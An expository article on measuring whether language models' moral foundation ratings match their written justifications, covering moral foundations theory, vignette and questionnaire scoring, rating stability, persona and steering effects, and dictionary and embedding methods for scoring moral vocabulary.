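# Consistency between language models' moral ratings and their written reasoning

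## Moral ratings, written justifications and moral foundations

To study the moral values a language model expresses, researchers often borrow questions from psychology. One describes a girl who ignores her father's orders by taking the car after her curfew. The model rates how wrong her behaviour is from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) also let the models add a comment on the next line to explain their rating.

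In an invented example, a model rates a scene 3, "very wrong", and comments, "She could have crashed, and nobody at home would have known where she was." The psychologists who wrote the scene meant it as a case of disobedience, so the 3 counts toward the model's score for respect for authority. But the comment is about injury and worry, and doesn't mention obedience. The model could have given the same 3 with the comment "A daughter should do as her father tells her".

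A single answer of this kind proves little. Over a hundred scenes or more, researchers can average a model's ratings for each kind of moral concern and measure the moral vocabulary of its text, for instance with dictionaries that assign words to concerns. They can then check whether the concerns that stand out in the ratings also stand out in the text. A rating here is any number that a model gives on a fixed scale, for how wrong an act is or how relevant a consideration is. A justification is the text that a model writes to explain a judgment, usually after giving it.

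### Moral foundations theory

The names for the different kinds of moral concern come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the four claims the theory is based on: part of human morality is innate, culture then shapes it, people mostly judge by quick intuition, and there are several basic moral concerns that can conflict. These concerns are called foundations, and the theory traces each of the original five to a problem that early humans had to solve. Care comes from the need to protect children, fairness from the gains of dealing honestly with a partner, and loyalty from the need to hold coalitions together. Authority, which covers respect for rank and tradition, comes from life within hierarchies. Sanctity, the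 concern with purity and degradation, began as a defence against infectious disease.

In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Nosek sorted the five moral foundations into two groups. They called care and fairness the individualizing foundations because these locate moral value in the individual, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations because these locate it in the group. The grouping caught on largely because it lines up with American politics. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, for some 64,000 liberals and 13,500 conservatives in the United States. Liberals scored 3.68 on care and 3.76 on fairness, but only 2.14 on loyalty, 2.12 on authority and 1.37 on sanctity. Conservatives scored between 3.00 and 3.32 on all five. The participants had found a research website on their own and chosen to take part,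 so the exact values describe the site's visitors rather than the country.

Liberty was a later addition to the list. Iyer and colleagues wrote eleven new questions about it after libertarians objected that the theory left out the value they cared about most. The answers fell into two clusters, one about economic liberty, such as the right of successful business people to enjoy their wealth, and one about "lifestyle" liberty, the freedom to live as one likes without infringing on others. Liberals averaged 2.32 on economic liberty and 3.89 on lifestyle liberty, while conservatives averaged 3.88 and 3.51. So a high "liberty" score can mean different things depending on which questions produced it.

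Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, note objections to the theory's claim of innateness and to its choice of foundations, which Suhler and Churchland criticized as "contrived". Zakharin, Bates and Jonason (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, review more objections. Some researchers think that the theory counts non-moral matters as moral and omits real virtues such as heroism. Others found no evidence that people inherit their scores, and concluded that scores reflect political attitudes instead of causing them. In Black samples, the correlation between foundations and politics is close to zero. A study of 27 countries gave little support to a division into five foundations. Zangari and colleagues judge the cross-cultural evidence much more favorably and write that the five-part structure emerged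 consistently. The large international dataset behind the original questionnaire gives both accounts some support. Five factors fit the answers better than the rival models did, but the fit was still poor, at 0.824 on an index where researchers usually look for 0.95. Zakharin and colleagues got a good fit only after splitting the binding foundations into five and adding several broader factors on top.

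The dispute over innateness matters little when comparing a model's ratings with its written reasoning, because one can sort acts and vocabulary under five or six headings without believing that they reflect evolved foundations. The statistical problem matters more. If answers about loyalty, authority and sanctity tend to rise and fall together, or group differently than the theory predicts, it is less clear what it means for a model to "stress authority" in its ratings, or what to look for in its prose.

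### The questionnaire and the vignettes

Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) introduced the standard test of the theory, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in *Mapping the Moral Domain*. The questionnaire has 30 scored items, six for each of the five original foundations, and two extra items that catch inattentive respondents. In half of the scored items, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). One such consideration is "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" (*Moral Foundations Questionnaire*). In the other half, respondents rate their agreement with statements, also on a six-point scale. One statement for authority, quoted in *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations*, a study of forgiveness, is "Respect for authority is something all children need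 to learn".

No item in either half describes a specific person's action. The developers meant the agreement items to capture judgments in context, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* fairly objects that these are general statements too. Someone may believe that children should respect authority and still be unbothered by one girl's late drive. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions* describes a newer version with 36 items, which divides fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit) but keeps the same general style.

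The Moral Foundations Vignettes, from 2015, take the opposite approach. They are 132 one-sentence scenes that all begin with "You see". In 116 of them, someone violates one of the six foundations, which include liberty. The other 16 show odd but harmless behaviour, such as drinking a whole cup of coffee with a stirring spoon. Respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is from 0 to 4, so the curfew scene is a typical item.

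How the designers chose the scenes matters for comparing ratings with reasons. About thirty American adults aged 18 to 40 rated each scene and then picked the main reason it was wrong from a list with one option for each foundation and one for "not morally wrong". The designers kept a scene only if at least 60 percent of respondents picked the intended foundation and fewer than 20 percent picked any one other foundation.

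| Foundation | Vignette, in paraphrase | Picked this foundation as the reason | Mean rating (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | A teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway | 83% | 3.4 |
| Fairness | A student copies a classmate's answers in a makeup exam | 100% | 3.4 |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | 84% | 2.0 |
| Authority | A girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after curfew | 81% | 2.5 |
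| Sanctity | A teenager urinates in the wave pool of a crowded amusement park | 84% | 3.4 |
| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée that she has to switch to his political party | 90% | 2.9 |

For the curfew scene, 81 percent of the thirty-odd respondents chose authority and 3 percent, or one person, chose care. The invented comment about a crash would therefore have been an unusual answer in the human sample. The vignette is labeled "authority" because of the reasons people gave, so the label applies to a language model only if the model rates the act for the same reason, which the rating alone cannot show.

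The questionnaire and the vignettes overlap but are not interchangeable. When about 400 people completed both, a person's questionnaire score for a foundation was the best predictor of how harshly they rated the matching vignettes, but the relationship was moderate, with standardized coefficients between 0.24 and 0.47. (A coefficient of 1 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in the score predicted an equal rise in the rating.) The relationship is not stronger partly because the tests differ in content. The fairness vignettes cover cheating and free riding but not inequality of race, gender or social structure. The liberty vignettes mostly show husbands, parents and bosses coercing people under their power. Conservatives rated these slightly less harshly than liberals did, but scored far higher than liberals on Iyer and colleagues' economic items. A model could therefore score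 high on liberty on one test and low on the other without giving inconsistent answers.

### Reasons before and after the answer

It matters whether a model writes its reasons before or after its rating, because language models produce text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything already written. If a model writes two paragraphs about obedience and road safety before its rating, those paragraphs can raise or lower the rating. If it writes a rating of 3 first, the comment that follows cannot have affected the rating, but the rating can affect the comment, since the model is likely to continue with a remark that suits a 3.

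Text that a model writes before its rating is reasoning, at least in the sense that it had the chance to shape the answer, while text written afterward is a justification. The comments that Kirgis collected are justifications, because the prompt had the model give the number first. The distinction is somewhat less clear for newer models, because developers now train many of them to write a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer, often where the user does not see it. The order then becomes reasoning, number, comment. The comment may repeat considerations that shaped the rating or leave them out, and a reader who sees only the number and the comment cannot check which.

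Moral foundations theory holds that people, too, judge first and find reasons afterwards. This is one of the theory's four claims, and it comes from Haidt's 2001 work, which described moral judgment as a fast intuition. The respondents who tested the vignettes also rated first and then gave a reason, but they chose that reason from seven options. A model writes its own sentence, which can mention harm, obedience and trust all at once, so its justification is richer than a choice from a list and much harder to score.

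### Why the comparison matters

Researchers have based many of their claims about language models' moral values on ratings alone. In an early and much-imitated paper, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) asked several versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM every item of the questionnaire 50 times. They took the most frequent answer to each item, computed five foundation scores for each model and measured how far those scores were from the averages of human groups. Most of the models were closest to politically conservative respondents, and the researchers suggested that the training data might lean slightly conservative. Newer systems have replaced all of these models, so the finding is not evidence about current ones, but researchers still infer a model's morals from a few dozen ratings in the same way.

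The same researchers also tested whether the foundations carry over to other tasks. They wrote prompts that made one GPT-3 model score as high as possible on a chosen foundation, then had it decide how much to give to the charity Save the Children. The model gave 39 percent less with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt. The prompts did change the model's donations, but hardly in the direction the word "care" suggests. This is one experiment on one old model, with 20 runs for each prompt, and it concerns sums of money, not explanations. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a foundation that stands out in questionnaire scores will affect other tasks in the expected way.

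Most users never see a model's moral ratings, only its written advice. When a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a daughter who took the car at midnight, the moral emphasis of the advice may influence how the parent talks to her. If the model rates disobedience severely but writes almost entirely about accidents and worry, then the parent, a regulator or the company that trained the model would learn very little about its advice from a profile built on its ratings.

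## What a moral rating measures

A rating profile is only five or six numbers, the model's average rating for each foundation. Producing them takes several choices, some of which can change the profile even when the model stays the same.

### From a prompt to a number

Kirgis sent each vignette to the model as a separate request, so no answer could depend on an earlier one. Putting the whole test into one conversation, much as a person would take it, keeps earlier answers in the model's context, but models often fail to return usable ratings this way. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, asked for up to 68 ratings at a time, and Google's Gemini Pro returned a usable set in only three of 200 attempts.

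A model can rate the curfew scene 3 on one call and 4 on the next, even with the same prompt. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Kirgis averaged ten calls for most models. Abdulhai and colleagues kept the most frequent of 50 answers, which discards the spread, so a model that answers 3 in 26 runs and 0 in the other 24 gets the same score as a model that always answers 3.

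If the provider reveals the probabilities, a researcher can compute the expected score without any sampling:

expected score = Σ s × p(s)

Here s runs over the options on the scale, and p(s) is the probability that the model gives option s. The average rating over repeated calls would approach this result, as long as the sampling settings don't change the probabilities.

Kirgis used only the three most likely tokens. Suppose a model gives "3" a probability of 0.60, "4" a probability of 0.25 and "2" a probability of 0.05. The sum is

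3 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.05 = 2.90.

But these probabilities add up to 0.90. Rescaling them to add up to one changes the score from 2.90 to 2.90/0.90, or 3.22. Which figure is better depends on which tokens have the missing 0.10. If those tokens are not ratings, 3.22 is the correct average of the numerical answers. If they are "0" and "1", each must have exactly 0.05, since neither made the top three, and the full expected score is 2.95. The plain sum counts all the missing probability as "not at all wrong", so it can be too low but never too high.

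Kirgis's published formula has no rescaling step. He could apply it only to xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, so the scoring method alone could make those models look slightly more lenient than the rest. The effect is probably small, since rescaling adds about 0.03 to a score near 3 when the top three options hold 99 percent of the probability. Averages of ten calls also have some error. With a probability of 0.05 on each of "0", "1" and "2" in the example, such an average would typically differ from the expected score by about 0.3 on a single vignette.

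Rescaling can also mislead, because it produces a score even when the model would have written something other than a rating. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They kept only the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 and rescaled them to add up to one. NorMistral-7B, a Norwegian model, then almost always scored 1, which is also the digit with the lowest number in its vocabulary. Ending the prompt with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:", produced more varied scores. When they tried four wordings of this cue on two of the models, the order of the foundations mostly stayed the same, but the scores shifted.

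### From numbers to a profile

The profile consists of the average rating for each foundation, and it depends heavily on which scenes are in the test. On the 0–4 scale, people gave the employee who jokes with competitors a mean of 2.0. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) lists another loyalty scene, in which the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans, with a human mean of 2.8. A model that rates both scenes 2 has a loyalty average of 2.0 whichever of them the test includes, but it agrees with people about the employee and is more lenient than they are about the ambassador.

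Kirgis therefore subtracted the human mean from the model's rating scene by scene and then averaged the differences within each foundation:

difference for a foundation = average of (model's rating − human mean for the same scene)

For the two jokes, the result is −0.4. The subtraction removes the general severity of the scenes, but also makes the profile depend on which people rated them. If about thirty people judged a scene and their ratings typically varied by one point, the mean rating is uncertain by almost 0.2, though this matters less after averaging over many scenes.

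The choice of comparison population can matter more. Abdulhai and colleagues added up the absolute differences between a model's five questionnaire scores and a group's averages. For Google's PaLM, the total was 0.90 compared with conservative students in South Korea and 4.38 compared with liberal students in the United States.

Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance, a more refined measure that accounts for how people's scores vary together. If people who score high on care also tend to score high on fairness, a model that scores high on both is less unusual, and so less distant, than a model that scores high on one and low on the other. Their reference group was 1,282 Norwegians, and scores for each foundation could range from 6 to 36. A version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4 billion parameters scored 33.0 on care, 1.5 standard deviations above the human mean of 26.7.

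A model's overall distance from human scores can shrink even as some of its individual scores move further from the human means. In one experiment, Andersen and Dichas altered Gemma's internal activations, and its distance from the Norwegians fell from 5.42 to 1.87. But its authority score rose from 22.1 to 25.4, against a human mean of 22.0, and its sanctity score rose from 24.7 to 26.3, against a human mean of 20.0. The distance fell mainly because the care and fairness scores dropped and because the remaining excess was spread over all five foundations, as it often is in people.

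### What it means to emphasize a foundation

When researchers write that a model "emphasizes care", they may mean that it rates violations of care as very wrong, that it calls care highly relevant in the abstract, or that it scores higher on care than people do. A model can do any one of these without the others. Here are invented scores for one model:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
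| Average vignette rating (0–4) | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Average relevance on the questionnaire (0–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Human average for the same vignettes (0–4) | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Vignette rating minus human average | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

This model emphasizes fairness when judged by severity, care when judged by relevance, and loyalty when compared with people. These results are compatible. The model may rate suffering as the most important consideration in ethics and still rate chuckling at a stranger as only moderately wrong. It may also rate disloyal jokes more harshly than most people do and still rate cheating as worse.

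*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the different meanings of a moral rating can be confused. The study collected a rating and a one-sentence justification for each of 90 vignettes from GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V-3. Averaged over the models, fairness violations got the highest ratings, 2.86, and loyalty violations the lowest, 1.50. (The discussion section names liberty as the lowest, which does not match the reported results.) All six models rated violations of the individualizing foundations, care and fairness, as more wrong than violations of the binding foundations. The difference ranged from 0.53 points for Grok 3 to 0.93 for Claude.

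From this, Oliver and colleagues conclude that the models weight care and fairness more heavily and may give one-sided advice where loyalty or authority is at stake. But they compared raw ratings, without subtracting a human baseline, and the human respondents were also lenient about disloyalty. In the vignettes tabulated in the previous section, people's ratings for care and fairness are about 0.8 points above their average for the three binding foundations. Those are single scenes, so they cannot give a reliable estimate of the human gap, but they show that GPT-4's gap of 0.74 may be no different from it. Kirgis did subtract a human baseline and found that the models judged care and fairness violations more severely than people did, and violations of the binding foundations less severely. The conclusion may therefore well be right, although the raw ratings do not establish it.

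### Are the models "hypocrites"?

Nunes and colleagues tested whether a model's abstract ratings are consistent with its concrete ones. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the questionnaire and 68 vignettes in the same conversation, 100 times in each order, and told them to return numbers without reasoning. Removing invalid answers left 189 runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. Newer models have long since replaced both, but other papers still cite the result.

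The researchers first measured consistency inside each test with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is close to 1 when runs with a high rating on one item of a foundation also have high ratings on the others. A common minimum is 0.7. GPT-4 averaged 0.81 on the questionnaire and 0.72 on the vignettes, while the human samples averaged 0.74 and 0.87, respectively. Claude reached 0.91 on the vignettes but only 0.46 on the questionnaire.

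Nunes and colleagues then tried to predict the vignette ratings from the questionnaire scores, as the designers of the vignettes had done with people. In people, the questionnaire accounted for 17 to 38 percent of the variation in vignette ratings. For the models, the figure was mostly below 8 percent and at most about 10 percent. Few of the links they found were between matching foundations. GPT-4's loyalty scores predicted its ratings of disloyalty, but Claude's sanctity scores predicted its ratings for every foundation, including liberty. The researchers concluded that the models contradict their professed values, and called this moral hypocrisy.

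The human and model figures are hard to compare because they reflect different kinds of variation. The human figures compare different people, some of whom care much more about authority than others. The model figures compare repeated runs of one model, which differ only through random sampling and the order of the questions. If a model gave the maximum rating to every care item and every care vignette in all 200 runs, its vignette ratings would match its questionnaire answers, but its questionnaire scores would predict nothing because they never change.

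Nunes and colleagues report that when the questionnaire came first, Claude 2.1 answered each of the 30 items the same way in every run. Its answers in those 99 runs, well over half of its data, therefore could not correlate with its responses to the vignettes. The researchers point out that the constant answers also explain the poor alpha of 0.46. Because Claude's questionnaire answers varied only when the vignettes came first, the odd predictive power of its sanctity scores may partly reflect the order of the tests.

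The result is still informative, particularly for GPT-4, whose answers varied more. The model's earlier answers were in its context, so a run that happened to begin with high authority scores could have continued with harsh ratings of disobedience, but this mostly didn't happen. Nunes and colleagues suggest that the models had learned which answers go together within a familiar test without grasping the concept that connects the two tests. That is possible, but a model with steady views and a little random noise in its answers would produce the same pattern.

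"Hypocrisy" is thus the wrong word for this finding. The word ordinarily implies pretence, and in the published version Nunes and colleagues concede that their definition is "to a great extent, stipulative" and that deception is probably a poor description of what the models do. Their measurements also don't establish hypocrisy by their own definition. They give the example of a person who calls fairness highly relevant and then rates copying in an exam as not at all wrong. Detecting that inconsistency requires comparing the levels of the two answers, but the regressions tested only whether the answers rise and fall together.

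Oliver and colleagues argue that divergence is to be expected because the questionnaire measures abstract principles and the vignettes measure concrete judgments. But people's answers to the two tests are moderately related despite this difference, so it is not a sufficient explanation. Later summaries have mostly kept the strong reading. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes a systematic gap between stated principles and applied judgments. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists "moral hypocrisy" alongside the finding that models' answers vary too little, but does not mention that the second could explain the first.

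### How stable the ratings are

Comparing a profile with a model's writing would have little point if the profile changed with every rerun. Simple repetition is the easiest test of stability to pass. Oliver and colleagues ran their vignettes five times in different orders. They report a temperature of 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely token, although they used public chat windows, which do not normally offer that control. Their main measure was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between vignettes rather than between reruns. It was between 0.69 and 0.77 for five of the models and 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

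Stability was much worse for some foundations. The correlation was 0.90 for Grok 3 on sanctity but 0.05 for Gemini on loyalty. The statistic itself may explain part of this. If a model rates nearly every disloyal act 1 or 2, its ratings vary little between vignettes, so a few changed answers are enough to push the correlation toward zero. The loyalty average, which is all a profile uses, can stay about the same.

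Unrelated text before the questions can also change the scores. Abdulhai and colleagues put 50 random pieces of dialogue from books before the questionnaire. GPT-3's care and authority scores changed, but its fairness and loyalty scores hardly did. PaLM's scores were steadier overall.

Reversing the answer options is a harder test. Andersen and Dichas first used 1 for the lowest rating and then for the highest, and converted the answers back to the same scale. Gemma's distance from the Norwegian average fell from 5.42 to 2.80, and the distance for Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, fell from 8.98 to 4.42. So the reversal removed about half of the apparent difference from people. The researchers saw no way to tell which version was closer to the truth and used the midpoint, which is correct only if the bias is equally strong in both directions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language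 Models?* (2025) also treats reversed options as a check on reliability, along with alternate forms of the items and changed sentence endings.

Some models' ratings do not depend on what the questions say. The questionnaire includes two control items with obvious answers. One asks whether being good at math matters to right and wrong, which it does not. Among the Norwegian respondents, 92.2 percent passed both items under the rule that Andersen and Dichas set. Three of the six models fell far short of that rate, yet their profiles were close to the human average on every foundation because they gave bland answers to everything. Judged by profile alone, they would have seemed the most human-like models in the study. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, passed with a probability of 99 percent on the normal scale and about 30 percent on the reversed one, as if it were choosing a position on the scale regardless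 of the labels.

According to Andersen and Dichas, Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that four models' moral profiles also varied with the language of the prompt. Aksoy asked the models the 36 items of the newer questionnaire in eight languages, 100 times per language. A model's English profile is therefore weak evidence about the advice it gives in, say, Arabic.

Instructions to play a role have the largest effects. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), one persona raised the average authority and sanctity scores across models, another raised loyalty and fairness scores, and a third lowered scores on most foundations. Andersen and Dichas compared a persona devoted to protecting individuals with one devoted to community and tradition. They added up how far each persona raised scores on its own group of foundations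 relative to the other persona. The total, which could be at most 60 points, was 32.6 for Gemma and about 20 for the two Qwen3 models.

A much blander persona also worked. The researchers told the models that they were adult Norwegians with a moderate moral outlook, randomly picked for a survey. This brought Gemma 44 percent and Qwen3-14B 62 percent closer to the Norwegian average, though the prompt included no information about how Norwegians had answered. It also raised Qwen3-8B's chance of passing the control items on the reversed scale from about 30 to about 98 percent. For that model, at least, the reversed questionnaire measured very little without a persona.

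Changing one foundation's score without changing the others is harder. Andersen and Dichas built a direction in the models' internal activations from a pair of sentences, one about loyalty and one about betrayal, and added it while the models answered. Gemma's loyalty score rose by 5.7 points, but sanctity rose by 5.9 and authority by 8.4. The method used only one pair of sentences and one layer of the network, so a better direction might isolate loyalty. Gemma's loyalty score may instead reflect a more general attachment to group and order, in which case its justifications for loyalty ratings could just as well mention tradition or obedience.

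## How moral vocabulary is measured in text

A model's rating is a number, but its justification is a sentence or two of prose. To compare them, researchers first have to decide which moral foundation the justification's words or ideas belong to. This gives them a vocabulary profile, the amount of language tied to each foundation in a model's justifications. They can count words from a fixed list, add up word weights derived from human readers' judgments, measure how close words lie to moral vocabulary in a mathematical space, or have a classifier or a judge read the whole justification. These methods can give different profiles for the same text.

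An invented comment on the curfew scene shows how they differ: "She disobeyed her father and put her own safety at risk." Most readers would find concerns about obedience and danger in it.

### Counting words from a list

The oldest tool, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, dates from 2009. Its 324 entries are 156 whole words and 168 word stems, according to *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*. A stem matches every word that begins with it, so one entry can cover "obey", "obeys" and "obeyed". Each of the five original foundations has a list of virtue words and a list of vice words, and an eleventh list holds general moral terms such as "wrong". A program looks up every word of a text and reports the matches for each list, often as a share of all words.

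*Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News* (Mokhberian, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020) includes a sample of the lists, with "safe" as a care virtue, "hurt" as a care vice, "father" as an authority virtue and "disobey" as an authority vice. If "safe" and "disobey" work as stems, the invented comment has two matches for authority and one for care among its eleven words.

Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, turned such counts into shares:

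share of a foundation = matches for that foundation / matches for all five foundations

The comment is then scored as 67 percent authority and 33 percent care. Simmons also merged each virtue list with its vice list, because he wanted to know which foundation a text was about, regardless of whether it praised or condemned. Merging them suits justifications of wrongness ratings, where "disobeyed" and "father" both indicate authority.

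The second version of the dictionary has 2,014 words, each in exactly one of ten lists. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* reports an average of about 210 words per list, compared with 32 in the first version. *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use* describes how two of the developers selected candidate words and the team then computed how typical each word was of its foundation. Provalis Research, a company that sells text-analysis software, reports that the new lists had higher average validity than the old ones in a test on essays of about 100 words. This result is encouraging, but the essays are not closely comparable to models' comments, which are often a single sentence.

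The main problem with word counts is that they ignore context and unlisted words. The other invented comment on the curfew scene, "She could have crashed, and nobody at home would have known where she was," expresses only worry about the girl, yet it may not contain any listed care words. If it contains no words on any list, Simmons's formula divides zero by zero. Zangari and colleagues warn that simple word lists often miss moral judgments that depend on context.

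Word lists also produce false matches. The words listed under loyalty virtues include "family" and "group", and those under loyalty vices include "foreign", "individual" and "immigrant". A justification that condemns cruelty to an immigrant would therefore add to the model's loyalty count.

### Weights from human readers

A third dictionary, the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, replaces the yes-or-no lists with weights. More than 500 participants read almost 1,000 news articles and highlighted passages they thought reflected a given foundation, according to the Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary*. A word's weight for a foundation is the number of times participants highlighted it divided by the number of times they saw it. If participants looking for authority saw a word 200 times and highlighted it 50 times, its authority weight is 0.25. The dictionary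 gives each of its 3,270 words five such weights.

To score a text, Simmons added up the weights of all its dictionary words. Suppose that three words of the invented comment are in the dictionary, with these made-up weights:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disobeyed | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| father | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
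| safety | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Sum | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Share of total | 26.5% | 14% | 19% | 29% | 11.5% |

Authority and care still score highest, but by a much smaller margin than in the word count, and the comment now appears to contain some sanctity. The scores are closer partly because some words are ambiguous, as "father" can suggest family loyalty as well as rank. Participants also highlighted passages, so a word could gain weight because it appeared near a moral one. A single profile from this dictionary is therefore hard to interpret, and a small difference between two models' profiles may correspond to a large difference in what they wrote.

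The main weakness of the weights is that they reflect how words are used in news articles. "Safety" appears with different words in a report on factory inspections than in a remark about a teenager with a car, but it has the same weight in both.

None of the three dictionaries covers liberty, so Simmons limited his study to the original five foundations. A model's liberty rating from the vignettes therefore can't be compared with its use of liberty vocabulary with these dictionaries. When a model explains why a man shouldn't make his fiancée switch political parties, words such as "rights" or "respect" either count toward another foundation or don't count at all.

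Researchers also choose which moral categories a dictionary uses. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) used crowd-sourced annotations to build a competing dictionary based on a theory that treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate. The same justifications would have a different profile under that dictionary's categories.

### Political labels in the prompt

Simmons used all three dictionaries to test whether a political label in the prompt changes a model's moral vocabulary. He took 3,000 short scenarios from two collections and asked models to explain, as a liberal or as a conservative, why the behaviour was moral or immoral, which made 12,000 prompts per model. The models were GPT-3, two versions of GPT-3.5 and Meta's OPT-30B, all now obsolete. Each response was at most 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words.

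The "liberal" prompts mostly produced a larger share of care and fairness words, and the "conservative" prompts a larger share of loyalty, authority and sanctity words. Of the 60 average differences (across four models, five foundations and three dictionaries), eleven went against the expected direction, each by less than one percentage point.

The count of 60 makes the result look stronger than it is. Shares add up to 100 percent, so if the label "conservative" raises the combined share of the binding foundations by three points, the share of care and fairness must fall by three. The dictionaries also share many words and were used to score the same texts. Even so, the pattern appeared in every model family, and the prompts for the compared texts differed only in their political label. The finding is good evidence that these older models could adjust their moral vocabulary to a label.

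Simmons's results are weaker evidence about how a model justifies its own judgments, because Simmons specified in the prompts which verdict the model should defend. They do show that moral vocabulary can change while the verdict stays fixed. A vocabulary profile therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, much as a rating profile does.

### FrameAxis

Kwak, An and colleagues (2020), in *FrameAxis*, developed a way to score words that are not on any list. It uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a long series of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. A word's numbers define a direction in space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

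Kwak and colleagues built each axis from a pair of opposites, such as "legal" and "illegal", by subtracting one embedding from the other. Mokhberian and colleagues adapted the idea to moral foundations by using whole word lists:

axis A = average embedding of the virtue words − average embedding of the vice words

Each word w in a text then gets a similarity s(w) to the axis:

s(w) = (A · w) / (‖A‖ × ‖w‖)

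The similarities lead to two scores for the text. In both formulas, n(w) is the number of times the word occurs:

bias = Σ n(w) × s(w) / Σ n(w)

intensity = Σ n(w) × (s(w) − b)² / Σ n(w)

Bias is the average similarity, so it is positive when the text leans toward the virtue words and negative when it leans toward the vice words. Intensity is the average squared distance from a baseline b, which is the bias of the whole collection of texts. Intensity is high when many words lie far from the baseline in either direction.

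Here are made-up similarities for the invented comment, with b set to zero for simplicity:

| Word | Care axis | Authority axis |
|---|---|---|
| disobeyed | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| father | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| safety | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| risk | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| the other seven words | 0 | 0 |

On the care axis, the similarities add up to zero, so the bias is 0. Their squares add up to 0.30, so the intensity is 0.30/11, or 0.027. On the authority axis, the bias is −0.20/11, or −0.018, and the intensity is 0.22/11, or 0.020. Care now has the higher intensity, although authority had twice as many matches in the word count. The change is largely due to "risk", which had no match in the word count but lies close to words for harm.

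The care scores also show why intensity is useful alongside bias. "Safety" and "risk" both concern danger to the girl, but they shift the care bias in opposite directions, which helps bring it to zero. Calculating intensity involves squaring, which removes the minus signs, so virtue and vice words count alike. If the comment contained "obeyed", with a similarity of 0.40 to the authority axis instead of −0.40, the authority intensity would still be 0.020, but the bias would rise from −0.018 to 0.055.

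This symmetry is exact only when the baseline is zero. With a baseline of 0.05, "disobeyed" is 0.45 away from it and "obeyed" only 0.35, so the comment scores 0.024 with the first word and 0.017 with the second. More importantly, a text can have high authority intensity without supporting authority. In Mokhberian and colleagues' data, liberal outlets' election headlines had the higher authority intensity, but the headlines leaned toward the vice words, which include terms for rebellion.

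Subtracting the embeddings of vice words from those of virtue words removes whatever the two sets have in common. "Obey" and "disobey", for example, are both about authority, and that shared meaning drops out. What remains is largely the contrast between good and bad, as authority words express it. The care axis may point in a similar direction, since it runs from "cruelty" to "compassion". A general condemnation such as "terrible" could then raise the intensity of every foundation at once. Researchers can check for this by measuring how similar the five axes are to each other and to a plain axis from "bad" to "good".

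Kirgis applied this method to models' one-sentence comments, using virtue and vice words from the extended dictionary and embeddings of 300 numbers per word. He reported intensity. He describes the method without specifying which texts set the baseline. If he used all the models' comments together, adding or removing one model would slightly change the other models' scores.

There is some evidence that FrameAxis captures what readers notice. Kwak and colleagues showed online workers two sets of ten word pairs, one that the method picked as typical of a group of restaurant reviews and one picked at random. The workers chose the method's set 87.5 percent of the time when it was based on bias and 75 percent of the time when it was based on intensity, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

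The evidence for moral foundations is weaker. Mokhberian and colleagues used about 35,000 tweets that people had labeled by foundation. They trained one simple classifier on the bias and intensity scores and another on embeddings of the whole tweet from BERT, an early language model. The two were about equally accurate, and both beat a baseline that guessed labels at random in proportion to their frequency.

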